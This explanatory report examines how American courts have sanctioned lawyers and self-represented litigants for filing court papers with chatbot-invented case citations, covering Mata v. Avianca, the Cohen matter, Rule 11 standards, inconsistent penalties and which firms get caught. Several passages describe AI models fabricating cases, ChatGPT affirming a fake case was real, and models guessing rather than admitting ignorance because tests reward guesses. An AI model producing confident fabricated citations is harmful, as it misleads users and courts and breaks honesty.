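# Selective enforcement and scapegoating in early AI accountability

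## What selective enforcement and scapegoating mean, and what the rules on AI use said

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, entered ordinary office work after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of its mistakes do harm, and the best-documented cases of people being held responsible for that harm involve lawyers. Since 2023, American judges have penalized lawyers, and people representing themselves in court, for filing papers that cite court decisions invented by a chatbot. Judges explain these penalties in published orders, so outsiders can see what went wrong, who paid and how much. This is seldom possible when an accountant or a hospital manager makes the same kind of mistake.

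Selective enforcement means penalizing some people for conduct that many others engage in without penalty. Enforcers may choose their targets deliberately, or the selection may be a matter of chance because only some cases come to light. American constitutional law uses the term more narrowly, for cases where officials single people out on a forbidden ground such as race. Scapegoating means blaming one person or group for something that is wholly or partly the fault of others or of a system. Both happen within an accountability regime, meaning the rules, detection methods, penalties and reporting duties that together make someone answer for a kind of harm.

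Suppose five lawyers in one city each file a brief that cites a made-up case. One opponent looks the case up and tells the judge, who fines the junior lawyer who signed the brief. Nobody notices the made-up cases in the other four briefs, so this is selective enforcement, though no one intended it. Suppose also that the junior lawyer's boss had told her to use the chatbot and given her an hour to finish. If the boss and the firm are not penalized, she is also a scapegoat, even though she did something wrong. The regime consists of the court's rule on signing, the opponent's habit of looking cases up, the fine, and whatever duty she now has to report it to her licensing body.

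### Where chance enters

Whether a citation error is caught depends partly on chance, including who reads the brief. After surveying three years of cases, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) concluded that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught" and the court went on to report it. When the filer does not check the citations, the work is left to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?*. People without lawyers usually have no subscription to a commercial legal database, so a lawyer who files against one of them is presumably less likely to be caught. The kind of error also matters. The best automated checker that Liu and colleagues tested reliably found cases that did not exist, but it did worse on wrong page references and on real cases cited for things they do not hold.

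Penalties vary even among the people courts catch. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, collected federal decisions under Rule 11, under which anyone who signs a court filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Individual fines ran from $250 to $7,500, and one lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 of the other side's legal costs. Some of that spread reflects conduct, since the lawyer with the largest bill had misused AI across four related lawsuits. But Rodriguez also describes three filings that each cited three fake cases. A Louisiana judge sanctioned one lawyer, and a California judge warned another. In the third, a 2024 New York case involving Michael Cohen, the judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and imposed no sanction, because the appeals court for that region requires proof of bad faith when the judge rather than the opponent raises the matter.

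Another question is who within a group takes the blame. Cohen, the client, had supplied the fake cases himself, and his lawyer filed them believing that another lawyer working for Cohen had found them. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a fake case came from Lexis+ AI, a research product that a leading legal publisher sells to lawyers. The judge held that good-faith use of a reputable tool is no excuse and fined the lawyer. Rule 11 lets courts sanction the lawyers, firms and parties behind a filing, but not the maker of the software. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others, since a court could check every brief by machine and still fine the wrong person.

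### Why AI systems invent citations

A language model learns which strings of words are likely by training on a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that a model trained this way will produce some plausible falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. These errors are most common for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of a court decision seem to be facts of this sort, and most decisions are obscure. Later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.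 The result is an invented, or "hallucinated", citation, which is a correctly formatted reference to a case, quotation or source that does not exist.

How often AI tools invent legal citations depends on the product. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users. About 25% of the citations were fake in the early versions, 1.23% in the best mid-2024 version and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which specialist tools that search a legal database hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In a more recent test of 33 models on Thai statutes, *NitiBench+* (2026) found that the best almost never invented a section of law, even when working from memory, while one model with special legal training did so 11.1% of the time. Models with a search tool did well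 if they used it. Thai statutes differ from American case law, but the gap between good and bad products is probably similar, so two equally careless people now run quite different risks.

### How many lawyers were using AI

In June 2023, when a New York judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, only a minority of lawyers used AI. In the American Bar Association (ABA) survey, 11% of respondents used it in 2023 and 30% in 2024, according to LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). In 2024 the share was 46% at firms with 100 or more lawyers and 18% among lawyers practising alone. The survey did not define AI. The ABA Journal published estimates for generative AI of 27% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, so the two figures for 2023 differ by a factor of more than two.

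Using AI then became normal for lawyers within about two years. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Survey* (2025), which questioned 390 lawyers at private US firms between November 2024 and January 2025, 54% used generative AI for at least one purpose, up from 35% a year before. Forty percent used it for legal research and 19% to prepare court filings, the two uses most likely to put a fake case before a judge. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reported that a year later 70% of firm lawyers used AI at least weekly and 47% at least three times a week. The most recent figure is 83%, from Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), which had more than 700 respondents that June.

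These surveys asked different questions of different people, and lawyers interested in AI may be more likely to answer them, so they are a poor guide to how fast adoption grew, though it clearly did grow. A more serious limit is that they measure AI use, which is lawful and often sensible, while courts punish lawyers for filing AI output without checking it. High adoption makes it likely that many lawyers have done this without being caught, but the surveys cannot show how many.

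### Were the rules unclear?

Existing rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. Under Rule 11, signing a court paper has been a kind of promise about its contents since 1938, and it has required a reasonable inquiry into the law since 1983. The judge in *Mata* needed no new rule to find that a fake opinion is not existing law. In November 2023, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had checked its output. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The court dropped the idea in June 2024, as UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) recounts. If that duty is too obvious to restate, it is hard to accept ignorance of it as an excuse.

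The ABA took much the same view in July 2024, thirteen months after the *Mata* fine, when it issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. Such opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Opinion 512 applies existing duties to the new tools. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do. They must review the AI's output, including citations, and correct any errors before submitting anything to a court. Senior lawyers must set clear policies for the people they supervise. Lawyers who bill by the hour may not charge for time the tool saved them.

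The opinion is less strict about work outside the courtroom. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread the whole set. Lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. They must also get informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. They have no general duty to disclose other uses. This guidance is reasonable, but two conscientious lawyers could read it and behave differently.

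Judges differed on whether lawyers had to tell the court they had used AI. Individual judges can set requirements for their own courtrooms through standing orders, and after *Mata* some did so for AI. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas was the first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT’s Debut*. By February 2024 there were 23 such orders, covering about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm, contrasts Judge Vaden, who required filers to name the AI program, identify where they had used it and certify that they had leaked no confidential information, with Judge Johnston in Illinois, who only reminded lawyers of their existing duties. A lawyer who checked every citation but did not disclose using a chatbot would comply with Johnston's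 order but violate Vaden's.

Some orders were unclear about what they covered. UNC Law Library notes that many confuse AI in general with generative AI, though the main legal databases have used AI to rank search results for decades. Read literally, an order to disclose any use of AI would apply to almost every lawyer who has done a database search. The rules have since multiplied without becoming much more uniform. In mid-2026, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, which includes court decisions as well as orders, listed 145 entries that required disclosure or verification, 357 that only urged caution and 5 that prohibited AI. One Texas county court requires a human with a Texas law licence to verify AI material against a non-AI source. The Illinois Supreme Court expressly permits AI in court proceedings. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules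 in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, which addresses the harm directly without restricting the tools they use.

The penalty for a breach was the least predictable part of the rules. Rule 11 has no schedule of fines. It limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the same conduct by the offender or others in a similar position, and leaves the judge to decide what that is. Lawyers at smaller firms often had no employer policy to guide them either. In the 2025 Law360 Pulse survey, 57% of respondents at firms of 100 or fewer lawyers reported no AI policy, compared with 4% at the largest firms.

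Not having been told the rules is a poor defence for citing a case that does not exist, but a fairly good one for not disclosing chatbot use. The distinction matters for fairness and for how people respond to the penalties.

### Deterrence or concealment

Courts justify these sanctions mainly as deterrence. Rodriguez argues that a rational lawyer weighs the time saved by not checking citations against the penalty, which deters more the more certain, severe and swift it is. The judge in *Mata* meant the $5,000 fine to deter both the lawyers who paid it (specific deterrence) and everyone who read about it (general deterrence). If this theory is right, the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations should fall as news of sanctions spreads, and it should fall faster where judges punish more reliably. Sanctioned lawyers should also rarely reoffend.

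The rival hypothesis is that sanctions lead people to conceal their AI use. People who see a colleague fined may conclude that the danger is being found out, and try to avoid getting caught, which criminologists call detection avoidance. If so, AI use would keep rising while disclosure lagged behind, even in front of judges who require it. People who discovered their own mistakes would correct them quietly or hope that nobody looked. Explanations given after an error surfaced would more often be evasive or blame someone else. The remaining errors would also shift toward kinds that are harder to spot, because a lawyer can quickly search for and remove cases that do not exist but still leave in a real case that does not support the argument.

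Both hypotheses predict fewer obviously fake cases, so a falling count would not show which is right. A rising count would not settle the question either. Rodriguez takes the growing number of cases as a sign that sanctions have failed to deter, but if the number of filings with fake citations doubles while the number of lawyers using AI triples, those lawyers are filing fake citations less often on average. Evidence on disclosure is also ambiguous. In a survey by Bloomberg Law (2026), four in ten law firm respondents said their firms do not disclose AI use on client bills. The firms may be concealing their AI use, or they may not mention it because no rule requires them to.

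Both can be true, since a frightened lawyer may check more carefully but also be less willing to admit mistakes. Sanctions also don't explain all concealment. The lawyers in *Mata* tried to obscure where their fake cases had come from, and the judge punished them partly for that. At the time, hardly anyone had heard of a lawyer being fined over a chatbot. Blaming the penalties for concealment would require showing that concealment grew after the penalties began.

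## How an invented citation becomes a court sanction

An invented citation reaches court when a lawyer drafts with AI and does not check the result, and someone signs and files it. If an opponent or the judge notices, the judge orders the lawyer to explain, decides whether the lawyer broke a rule and, if so, picks a penalty. The press may report the resulting order. The process can stop at any of these points, and the earlier it stops, the less outsiders learn about it. *Mata v. Avianca* went through every step, and the judge's opinion records nearly all of them.

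### A brief that nobody checked

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because a treaty on international flights set a two-year deadline for suing. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. Steven Schwartz, who did the work, had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. Judge Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* that Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

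He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and got a general discussion that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Judge Bush (2026) notes in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, drawing on earlier decisions, that AI tools are more likely to invent cases when little or no real authority supports the lawyer's argument.

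A drafter who looks up the cases before filing can delete the invented ones without anyone outside the office knowing. Schwartz looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he did not disclose this. His testimony left it unclear whether he searched before filing the brief or only afterwards.

Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases it cited. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed that the research was sound. The signer's review is a firm's last chance to catch an error before filing, but it adds no protection if the signer simply trusts the drafter.

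### Who notices

Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Opponents also reported bad citations in the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), where a prisoner's lawyers found five in two motions, and in *Whiting*, where a city raised the problem in a footnote to its brief. Opponents are well placed to catch a fake citation because they have to answer the argument it supports, but they can miss it.

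Federal prosecutors opposed a motion by Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, without noticing that it cited three invented cases. Cohen had served a prison sentence and was asking to end his supervised release early. He had got the cases from Google's chatbot Bard, which he took for a powerful search engine. The fakes came to light only because Cohen had brought in a second lawyer, Danya Perry, who wrote in her own brief that she could not verify them. Judge Furman (2024) points out in *United States v. Cohen* that the fake cases supported a point nobody disputed, that judges sometimes end supervised release early. Perry cited plenty of real cases for the same point.

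Undetected fake citations are probably concentrated in the routine parts of briefs, where they also do less damage. An opponent has a strong reason to look up a case that would defeat their argument and little reason to look up one that supports a routine point. The five citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* backed routine points, for which the lawyers later found real authority.

Sometimes the judge notices the invented citation. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac*, in the Southern District of Indiana, Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore could not find a case that the defence lawyer, Rafael Ramirez, had cited in October 2024. A partial review of Ramirez's other filings then found a fake case in each of two earlier briefs. Both had apparently gone unnoticed. Such checks happen only after somebody has been caught, and they do not always find more fakes. After *Johnson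 v. Dunn*, the lawyers' firm hired another firm, whose 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fakes.

Many disputes end before anyone has to check the citations closely. The parties may settle, or the judge may decide on grounds that make the cited cases irrelevant. Rule 11 also prevents a judge acting without a request from the other side from imposing a monetary sanction, unless the judge issued the order to explain before the claims were settled or voluntarily dismissed.

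### The challenge and the explanation

LoDuca forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and did nothing. Castel later wrote that if the lawyers had admitted what they had done at this stage, or soon after his first orders, "the record now would look quite different".

Judge Castel looked for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April 2023 ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz understood the significance of the order. LoDuca asked for another week, falsely saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then signed a sworn statement that Schwartz had written, attaching what ChatGPT had produced for all but one of the cases. The fake *Varghese* opinion starts as a wrongful-death claim and turns into a complaint by a passenger denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another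 fake decision cited itself as precedent.

On May 4 Castel issued a show-cause order, which requires someone to explain why the court should not sanction them. Three weeks later Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT, but said he had used it to "supplement" his research. At a hearing in June he conceded that it had been all of his research. He also changed his account of a screenshot in which ChatGPT said that *Varghese* was real. In May he offered it as evidence that the chatbot had misled him, but in June he said he already suspected the case was fake when he asked the question.

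Some matters end at this stage because the lawyer's response satisfies the judge. When Dinsmore first asked about the missing case, Ramirez withdrew it, said the citation was in error and apologized for the confusion. A judge with less time or curiosity might have accepted this explanation, and the fake citations in the other two briefs would have stayed in the record.

### What the $5,000 punished

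Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm jointly. He did not object to the use of AI as such, and he wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would have been unreasonable but not in bad faith. He found that Schwartz acted in bad faith after the brief was filed, by hiding that he could not find *Varghese*, concealing his reliance on ChatGPT, and giving misleading and shifting accounts of how he had used it. He held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing the brief without any inquiry, especially since LoDuca knew that Schwartz had no experience of the relevant federal law. LoDuca's sworn statement and his lie about the vacation made it worse.

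The lawyers also had to send the opinion to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. Castel did not order an apology, because he thought a compelled one would be insincere. He did not award Avianca its legal costs, because Avianca had not asked for them. He considered the lawyers' clean records, their embarrassment, and the publicity they had already suffered.

### Rule 11 and the question of bad faith

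Rule 11's reasonable-inquiry test applies when a lawyer files a paper and whenever the lawyer later stands by it. Sincere belief does not satisfy the test, because the standard is what a reasonable lawyer would have done. A reasonable lawyer would have checked a citation, since looking up a case takes minutes.

Under the rule, a violation can come before the court in two ways. An opponent can send the lawyer a motion for sanctions, but may file it only if the lawyer has not withdrawn or corrected the paper within 21 days, a period called the safe harbor. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects it in time, no judge makes a finding, and the public record shows at most that a brief was replaced. The judge can also act alone by issuing a show-cause order, in which case there is no safe harbor.

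The route also determines who receives the money. Under Rule 11, only a party that has filed a motion can recover its legal costs, and a judge acting alone can only order payment to the court. In *HoosierVac* the other side asked at the hearing for the money to go towards its lawyers' extra work, and Dinsmore had to refuse. An opponent who wants compensation therefore has to use a motion, which gives the offender three weeks to avoid any sanction. Rodriguez, who objects to this safe harbor, has made one of several proposals to amend the rule.

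Courts disagree about whether a judge who sanctions a lawyer on their own initiative must find bad faith. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, requires it. That court reasons that a lawyer who has had no chance to withdraw a filing should be sanctioned only for something close to contempt of court, and that a lower standard might scare lawyers away from bold arguments. Judges in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Indiana, do not require bad faith, and Dinsmore quoted that court's maxim that "an empty head but a pure heart is no defense". In the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, the conduct must be "akin to contempt", but Judge Anna Manasco in *Johnson v. Dunn* did not think this meant subjective bad faith. She pointed out that the drafters of Rule 11 had abandoned a subjective standard because it was not working.

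The Second Circuit's worry makes sense when a lawyer argues for an unusual reading of the law. It seems much weaker for invented citations, because no legitimate argument depends on a case that does not exist.

The difference decided the outcome for Cohen's original lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz in *Mata*). Cohen had passed on Perry's suggestion that the motion should cite some cases, so when David Schwartz then received three, he assumed they came from her. He trusted her reputation and did not read them. Furman thought this was certainly negligent and "perhaps even grossly negligent", but he believed the explanation and did not sanction him. He also declined to sanction Cohen, who was entitled to rely on his lawyer and was not named in the show-cause order. Rule 11 covers only civil cases, but Furman used it as a guide alongside two other grounds that also require bad faith.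 A lawyer in Indiana who gave the same explanation in a civil case could not have used it as a defence.

Even within the Second Circuit, the line between carelessness and bad faith is unclear. LoDuca and David Schwartz each signed a brief without reading any of the cases it cited, because each trusted a colleague. Castel treated LoDuca's lack of any inquiry as bad faith, but Furman did not reach the same conclusion about David Schwartz. The two results can be reconciled, because LoDuca had more reason for doubt and went on to mislead the court, while David Schwartz learned of the problem only from the show-cause order. But a lawyer who has done only what David Schwartz did cannot be sure that the next judge will rule as Furman did.

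Rule 11 also does not apply to motions about discovery, when parties demand evidence from each other. Jessica Gunder, a law professor, listed this among the rule's weaknesses in 2024, as Rodriguez notes. The fake citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* were in discovery motions, so Manasco could not use Rule 11. Alabama's ethics rule on false statements did not clearly help, because it forbids only statements a lawyer knows are false. She relied instead on the court's inherent power, which lets judges protect their own proceedings without a written rule. Using that power requires a finding of bad faith or something equivalent, which she made. A partner at the firm defending Alabama's former prisons chief had pasted in ChatGPT's citations despite repeated warnings, and two other lawyers had let the motions go out under their names without checking them. She called the partner's conduct "recklessness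 in the extreme".

### How judges choose the amount

Nobody knows how large a penalty has to be to deter, so in practice judges look at what their colleagues have imposed and set the new penalty by comparison. Dinsmore found earlier fines of $2,000 to $5,000 and in February 2025 recommended $15,000 for Ramirez, or $5,000 for each of the three briefs. He wanted to exceed the earlier fines because Ramirez said he had not known that AI could invent cases, which Dinsmore took as proof that the smaller fines had failed to deter. That inference is doubtful, because larger fines would not have deterred a lawyer who had never heard of the earlier ones, unless their size had brought them more attention.

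In May 2025 the Southern District of Indiana judge with the final say set Ramirez's sanction at $6,000. The judge agreed that earlier penalties had not worked, but took account of the training Ramirez had taken, the damage to his reputation and his referral to the state's disciplinary commission. The judge rejected Ramirez's argument that the damage to his reputation had made any sanction pointless. The order does not explain why these considerations justified a $9,000 reduction.

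Two months later, Manasco decided against fines. She reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment deterred lawyers, courts would see far fewer invented citations. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to give a copy of her order to the client, opponent and judge in every pending case in which they appeared, and to every lawyer at their firm. For lawyers whose business depends on reputation, that may well be a harsher penalty than any fine so far. She chose not to suspend them because the outside review had found no other invented citations.

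Manasco also rejected two arguments for a lighter sanction. The firm argued that real cases supported the same points, and she called this "a stroke of pure luck". It also cited the bad publicity, and she said that courts do not leave professional discipline to the media. Castel and the *HoosierVac* judge had both given weight to publicity or lost reputation, so the same embarrassment reduces the penalty before some judges but not others.

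### From a warning to six figures

Courts have since gone beyond both the $7,500 fine and the $85,567.75 fee award that topped Rodriguez's collection.

In *Whiting* (March 2026), a set of appeals over a city fireworks show in Tennessee, a Sixth Circuit panel found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. It ordered each to pay $15,000, and both together to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for three appeals and double its other costs. A law firm's note, Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026), put the total at over $100,000. Judge Bush listed several aggravating factors. The lawyers were appealing earlier sanctions, both had been disciplined before for lack of candor, and they had refused to answer the show-cause order, calling it void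 because the court's clerk had signed it. The order had asked whether they used generative AI, and because they did not reply, the judges made no finding that AI was involved. In other cases, lawyers have denied using it.

The largest reported bill for fake citations in Oregon's federal court came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. In December 2025, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke fined a visiting lawyer $15,500 and dismissed the case. In March 2026, he ordered a local lawyer to pay 15% of $94,704.38 in costs and fees, or about $14,200, according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. The local lawyer had taken too little part in the case to stop a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The two orders total about $110,000. Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both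 degree and volume", the ABA Journal reported. The total may still change because the case was continuing in October 2026, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, an article by the software vendor Vaquill.

Most of that money covers the other side's legal bill. Fee awards depend heavily on how long the opponent fought and what its lawyers charged, so two people who filed the same fake case could owe very different sums. A dismissal can be a greater loss than either kind of payment, and the client bears it. In June 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition after the plaintiffs cited non-existent cases, then cited at least four more in a declaration filed less than 12 hours after the court's order about the first ones. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had used a tool called LegalAI.

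Courts have also continued to impose light sanctions or none. Shortly before Clarke's December order, another judge in the same federal district imposed no sanction for fake cases in a brief asking for legal fees, as Simon's order in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* records. Mealey's reported in *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025) that the lawyer had taken responsibility and that the plaintiff's side had given up the related fees and offered to educate others about AI. In California, a magistrate judge fined a lawyer only $250 but also struck out the motion to approve a settlement, barred the lawyer from refiling it and made a conduct referral, as Maatman, Noelle and Underwood describe in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026). In Maine, a lawyer had to take a course and write new procedures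 for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

Appeals courts have also differed on sanctions. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares two rulings issued four days apart. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit only admonished a lawyer whose few fake citations were in a routine passage and had not affected the result. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit took away a court-appointed defence lawyer's fees, removed the lawyer from the case and made a disciplinary referral over invented quotations and misstatements of precedent, which had delayed a criminal appeal. Bobb attributes the difference to the scale and effect of the errors, which is plausible, though the courts may also differ in temperament. In May 2026 a federal judge in Indiana, which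 is in the Seventh Circuit, cited the appeals court's guidance and cut a proposed $7,500 sanction to $2,000 (Konnath, 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*). Oregon's Court of Appeals, which faced a brief full of invented law in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025, opinion by Lagesen), has adopted a fixed monetary sanction for each fake citation.

Across these cases, how a lawyer responded to the challenge seems to matter more than the number of fake citations. The sanctions in *Whiting* and *Mata* depended on the lawyers' defiance or deceit, while prompt admission helped the lawyers in *Dec* and *Green Building*. But the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* confessed within days and were still disqualified from the case and ordered to circulate their reprimand.

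### Publicity

General deterrence works only if other lawyers hear about the penalty, so Manasco sent her order for publication in the official reports. Bar associations also spread the news. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar's blog NWSidebar, recommended *Couvrette* as a teaching tool because it was so extreme. But a judge who deals with a fake case by a quiet word at a hearing leaves no written decision to collect, and the decisions reporters choose are unlikely to be typical.

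News coverage can also mislead people about the size of a sanction. The website 404 Media reported that Ramirez had been told to pay $15,000, when Dinsmore had only recommended that amount. A lawyer who read that story and missed the May order would think the penalty was $15,000 instead of $6,000.

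## Who is caught and who is punished

The fullest public record of AI errors in court is a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and research fellow at the business school HEC Paris. It covers cases in which a judge has confirmed that AI made something up or the lawyers have admitted it. Basu and Church reported in *Top law firm apologises to bankruptcy judge for AI hallucination* that the database held more than 900 US cases in April 2026. It includes only people who were caught, and they may not be representative of everyone who makes these mistakes.

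### The share of small firms

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an October 2025 study by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, worked out which lawyers these were. She took every US case in the database between June 2023, the month of the *Mata* fine, and October 7, 2025 in which a lawyer, paralegal or federal defender had apparently filed AI errors. She removed a duplicate and two cases that involved people without lawyers, which left 114. She read the court orders to see which side had filed the errors, identified the lawyer's firm, and took its size from its website or a legal directory. If a lawyer had no website and the firm's name suggested a one-person office, she guessed that the lawyer practised alone.

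The 114 cases produced 129 entries for firms, because some filings involved lawyers from more than one firm. Solo practices made up 50.4% of the entries (65) and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers 39.5% (51). Another 11 were private firms with more than 25 lawyers, and two were government offices. Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the errors in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family cases, which often have no ordinary plaintiff and defendant.

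Whether small firms are over-represented depends on how many litigators work at them. Pfefferkorn gives no count, though she describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". If a share *s* of litigators in private practice work at firms of 25 or fewer, a small-firm litigator was (116 ÷ 11) × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s* times as likely to appear in the sample as a litigator at a larger firm. The first part of this relative risk is the ratio of small-firm entries to larger-firm entries, and the rest corrects for the number of litigators in each group.

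| Assumed share of litigators at firms of 25 or fewer | Relative risk for a small-firm litigator |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 |
| 60% | 7.0 |
| 75% | 3.5 |
| 85% | 1.9 |
| 91% | 1.0 |

Small-firm litigators were over-represented unless they make up more than about 91% of all litigators in private practice, which seems very unlikely because large firms employ a great many litigators. If their true share is around three quarters, which is a guess, a small-firm litigator was about 3.5 times as likely to appear as one at a larger firm. With only 11 larger firms to compare against, chance alone could put that figure anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.5. Five repeat offenders, all from solo or small practices, account for 12 of the cases, but counting each of them once lowers the estimate only to 3.3.

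The result depends on what is counted. In the ABA's 2024 survey, solo lawyers were much less likely than big-firm lawyers to use AI, so the gap per AI user is probably wider than the gap per litigator. The gap per brief might be narrower, if a solo lawyer with dozens of small cases files more briefs than a big-firm lawyer who works on two. Counting by firm would probably reverse the result, because solo practices vastly outnumber large firms and each large firm has many more lawyers who could make a mistake.

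### Is this bias?

These figures cannot be used to test whether judges are biased in the sense of punishing small firms for what they forgive in large ones, because Pfefferkorn did not compare penalties by firm size. Small firms may file more fake citations than others, or they may file no more but have opponents who find more of them.

Small firms have less help with research. A lawyer without a full subscription to a legal database has more reason to ask a free chatbot for cases, as Schwartz did in *Mata*. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Paid tools do not guarantee accuracy, though. Six of the 34 cases involved AI products from Westlaw, one of the two main legal databases, and three involved products from its rival Lexis. Cost explains the choice of tool better than it explains the failure to check, since anyone can search for a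 case on Google Scholar for free.

Large firms also have junior lawyers, paralegals and librarians who check citations before filing, and the errors they correct never reach the court. Charlotin told Basu and Church that AI errors in big firms' filings are very rare. Pfefferkorn notes that lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads and few support staff, and that illness and family duties take time from their work. If these pressures produce more errors, small firms' share of the recorded errors at least partly reflects a real difference in how often they make them.

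A lawyer's chance of being caught probably also depends on the opponent. Plaintiffs' lawyers outnumber defendants' lawyers in the sample by 64 to 35. The comparison group is easier to find here because an ordinary lawsuit has one side of each. Part of the imbalance may arise because defendants in cases such as debt collection often have no lawyer. Another part may arise because people who sue an employer or an insurer often hire a small firm, while the other side can afford to have someone look up every citation. A small firm that faces another small firm probably gets less scrutiny. That would be selective enforcement through unequal chances of detection, without any ill will.

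A larger firm can also afford to repair the harm it causes. In an Alabama bankruptcy case in 2025, opposing lawyers found fabricated citations and quotations in a motion by a lawyer at Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, a large national firm. The firm voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees, and Judge Christopher Hawkins then declined to sanction it, partly because of what it had spent on repairing the harm, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. Hawkins had issued a show-cause order, so the matter was already on record. A firm that compensated its opponent before any judge noticed would not appear in a database, and nobody knows how often this happens.

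Published cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could run an automated citation checker over a random sample of briefs from firms of every size to find out which firms file citation errors, whether or not anyone caught them.

### People without lawyers

Pfefferkorn excluded another 160 US cases in which self-represented litigants filed the errors. These litigants made up 58% of the combined total, and in June 2026 UNC Law Library put their share at about 60%.

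Self-represented litigants are the largest group in the record, but courts usually treat them more gently than lawyers. *Citing the Unseen* (2026), a comparison of several countries, reports that about 90% of nearly 800 incidents up to late 2025 led to no formal professional sanction. The figure is high partly because courts cannot refer people without a licence to a licensing body. But courts have also been lenient in individual cases. A British tribunal declined to award costs against a self-represented claimant, reasoning that AI was "a relatively new tool which the public is still getting used to". A family court in Singapore ordered a litigant who had used ChatGPT to pay about S$1,000 and to declare any use of generative AI in future filings.

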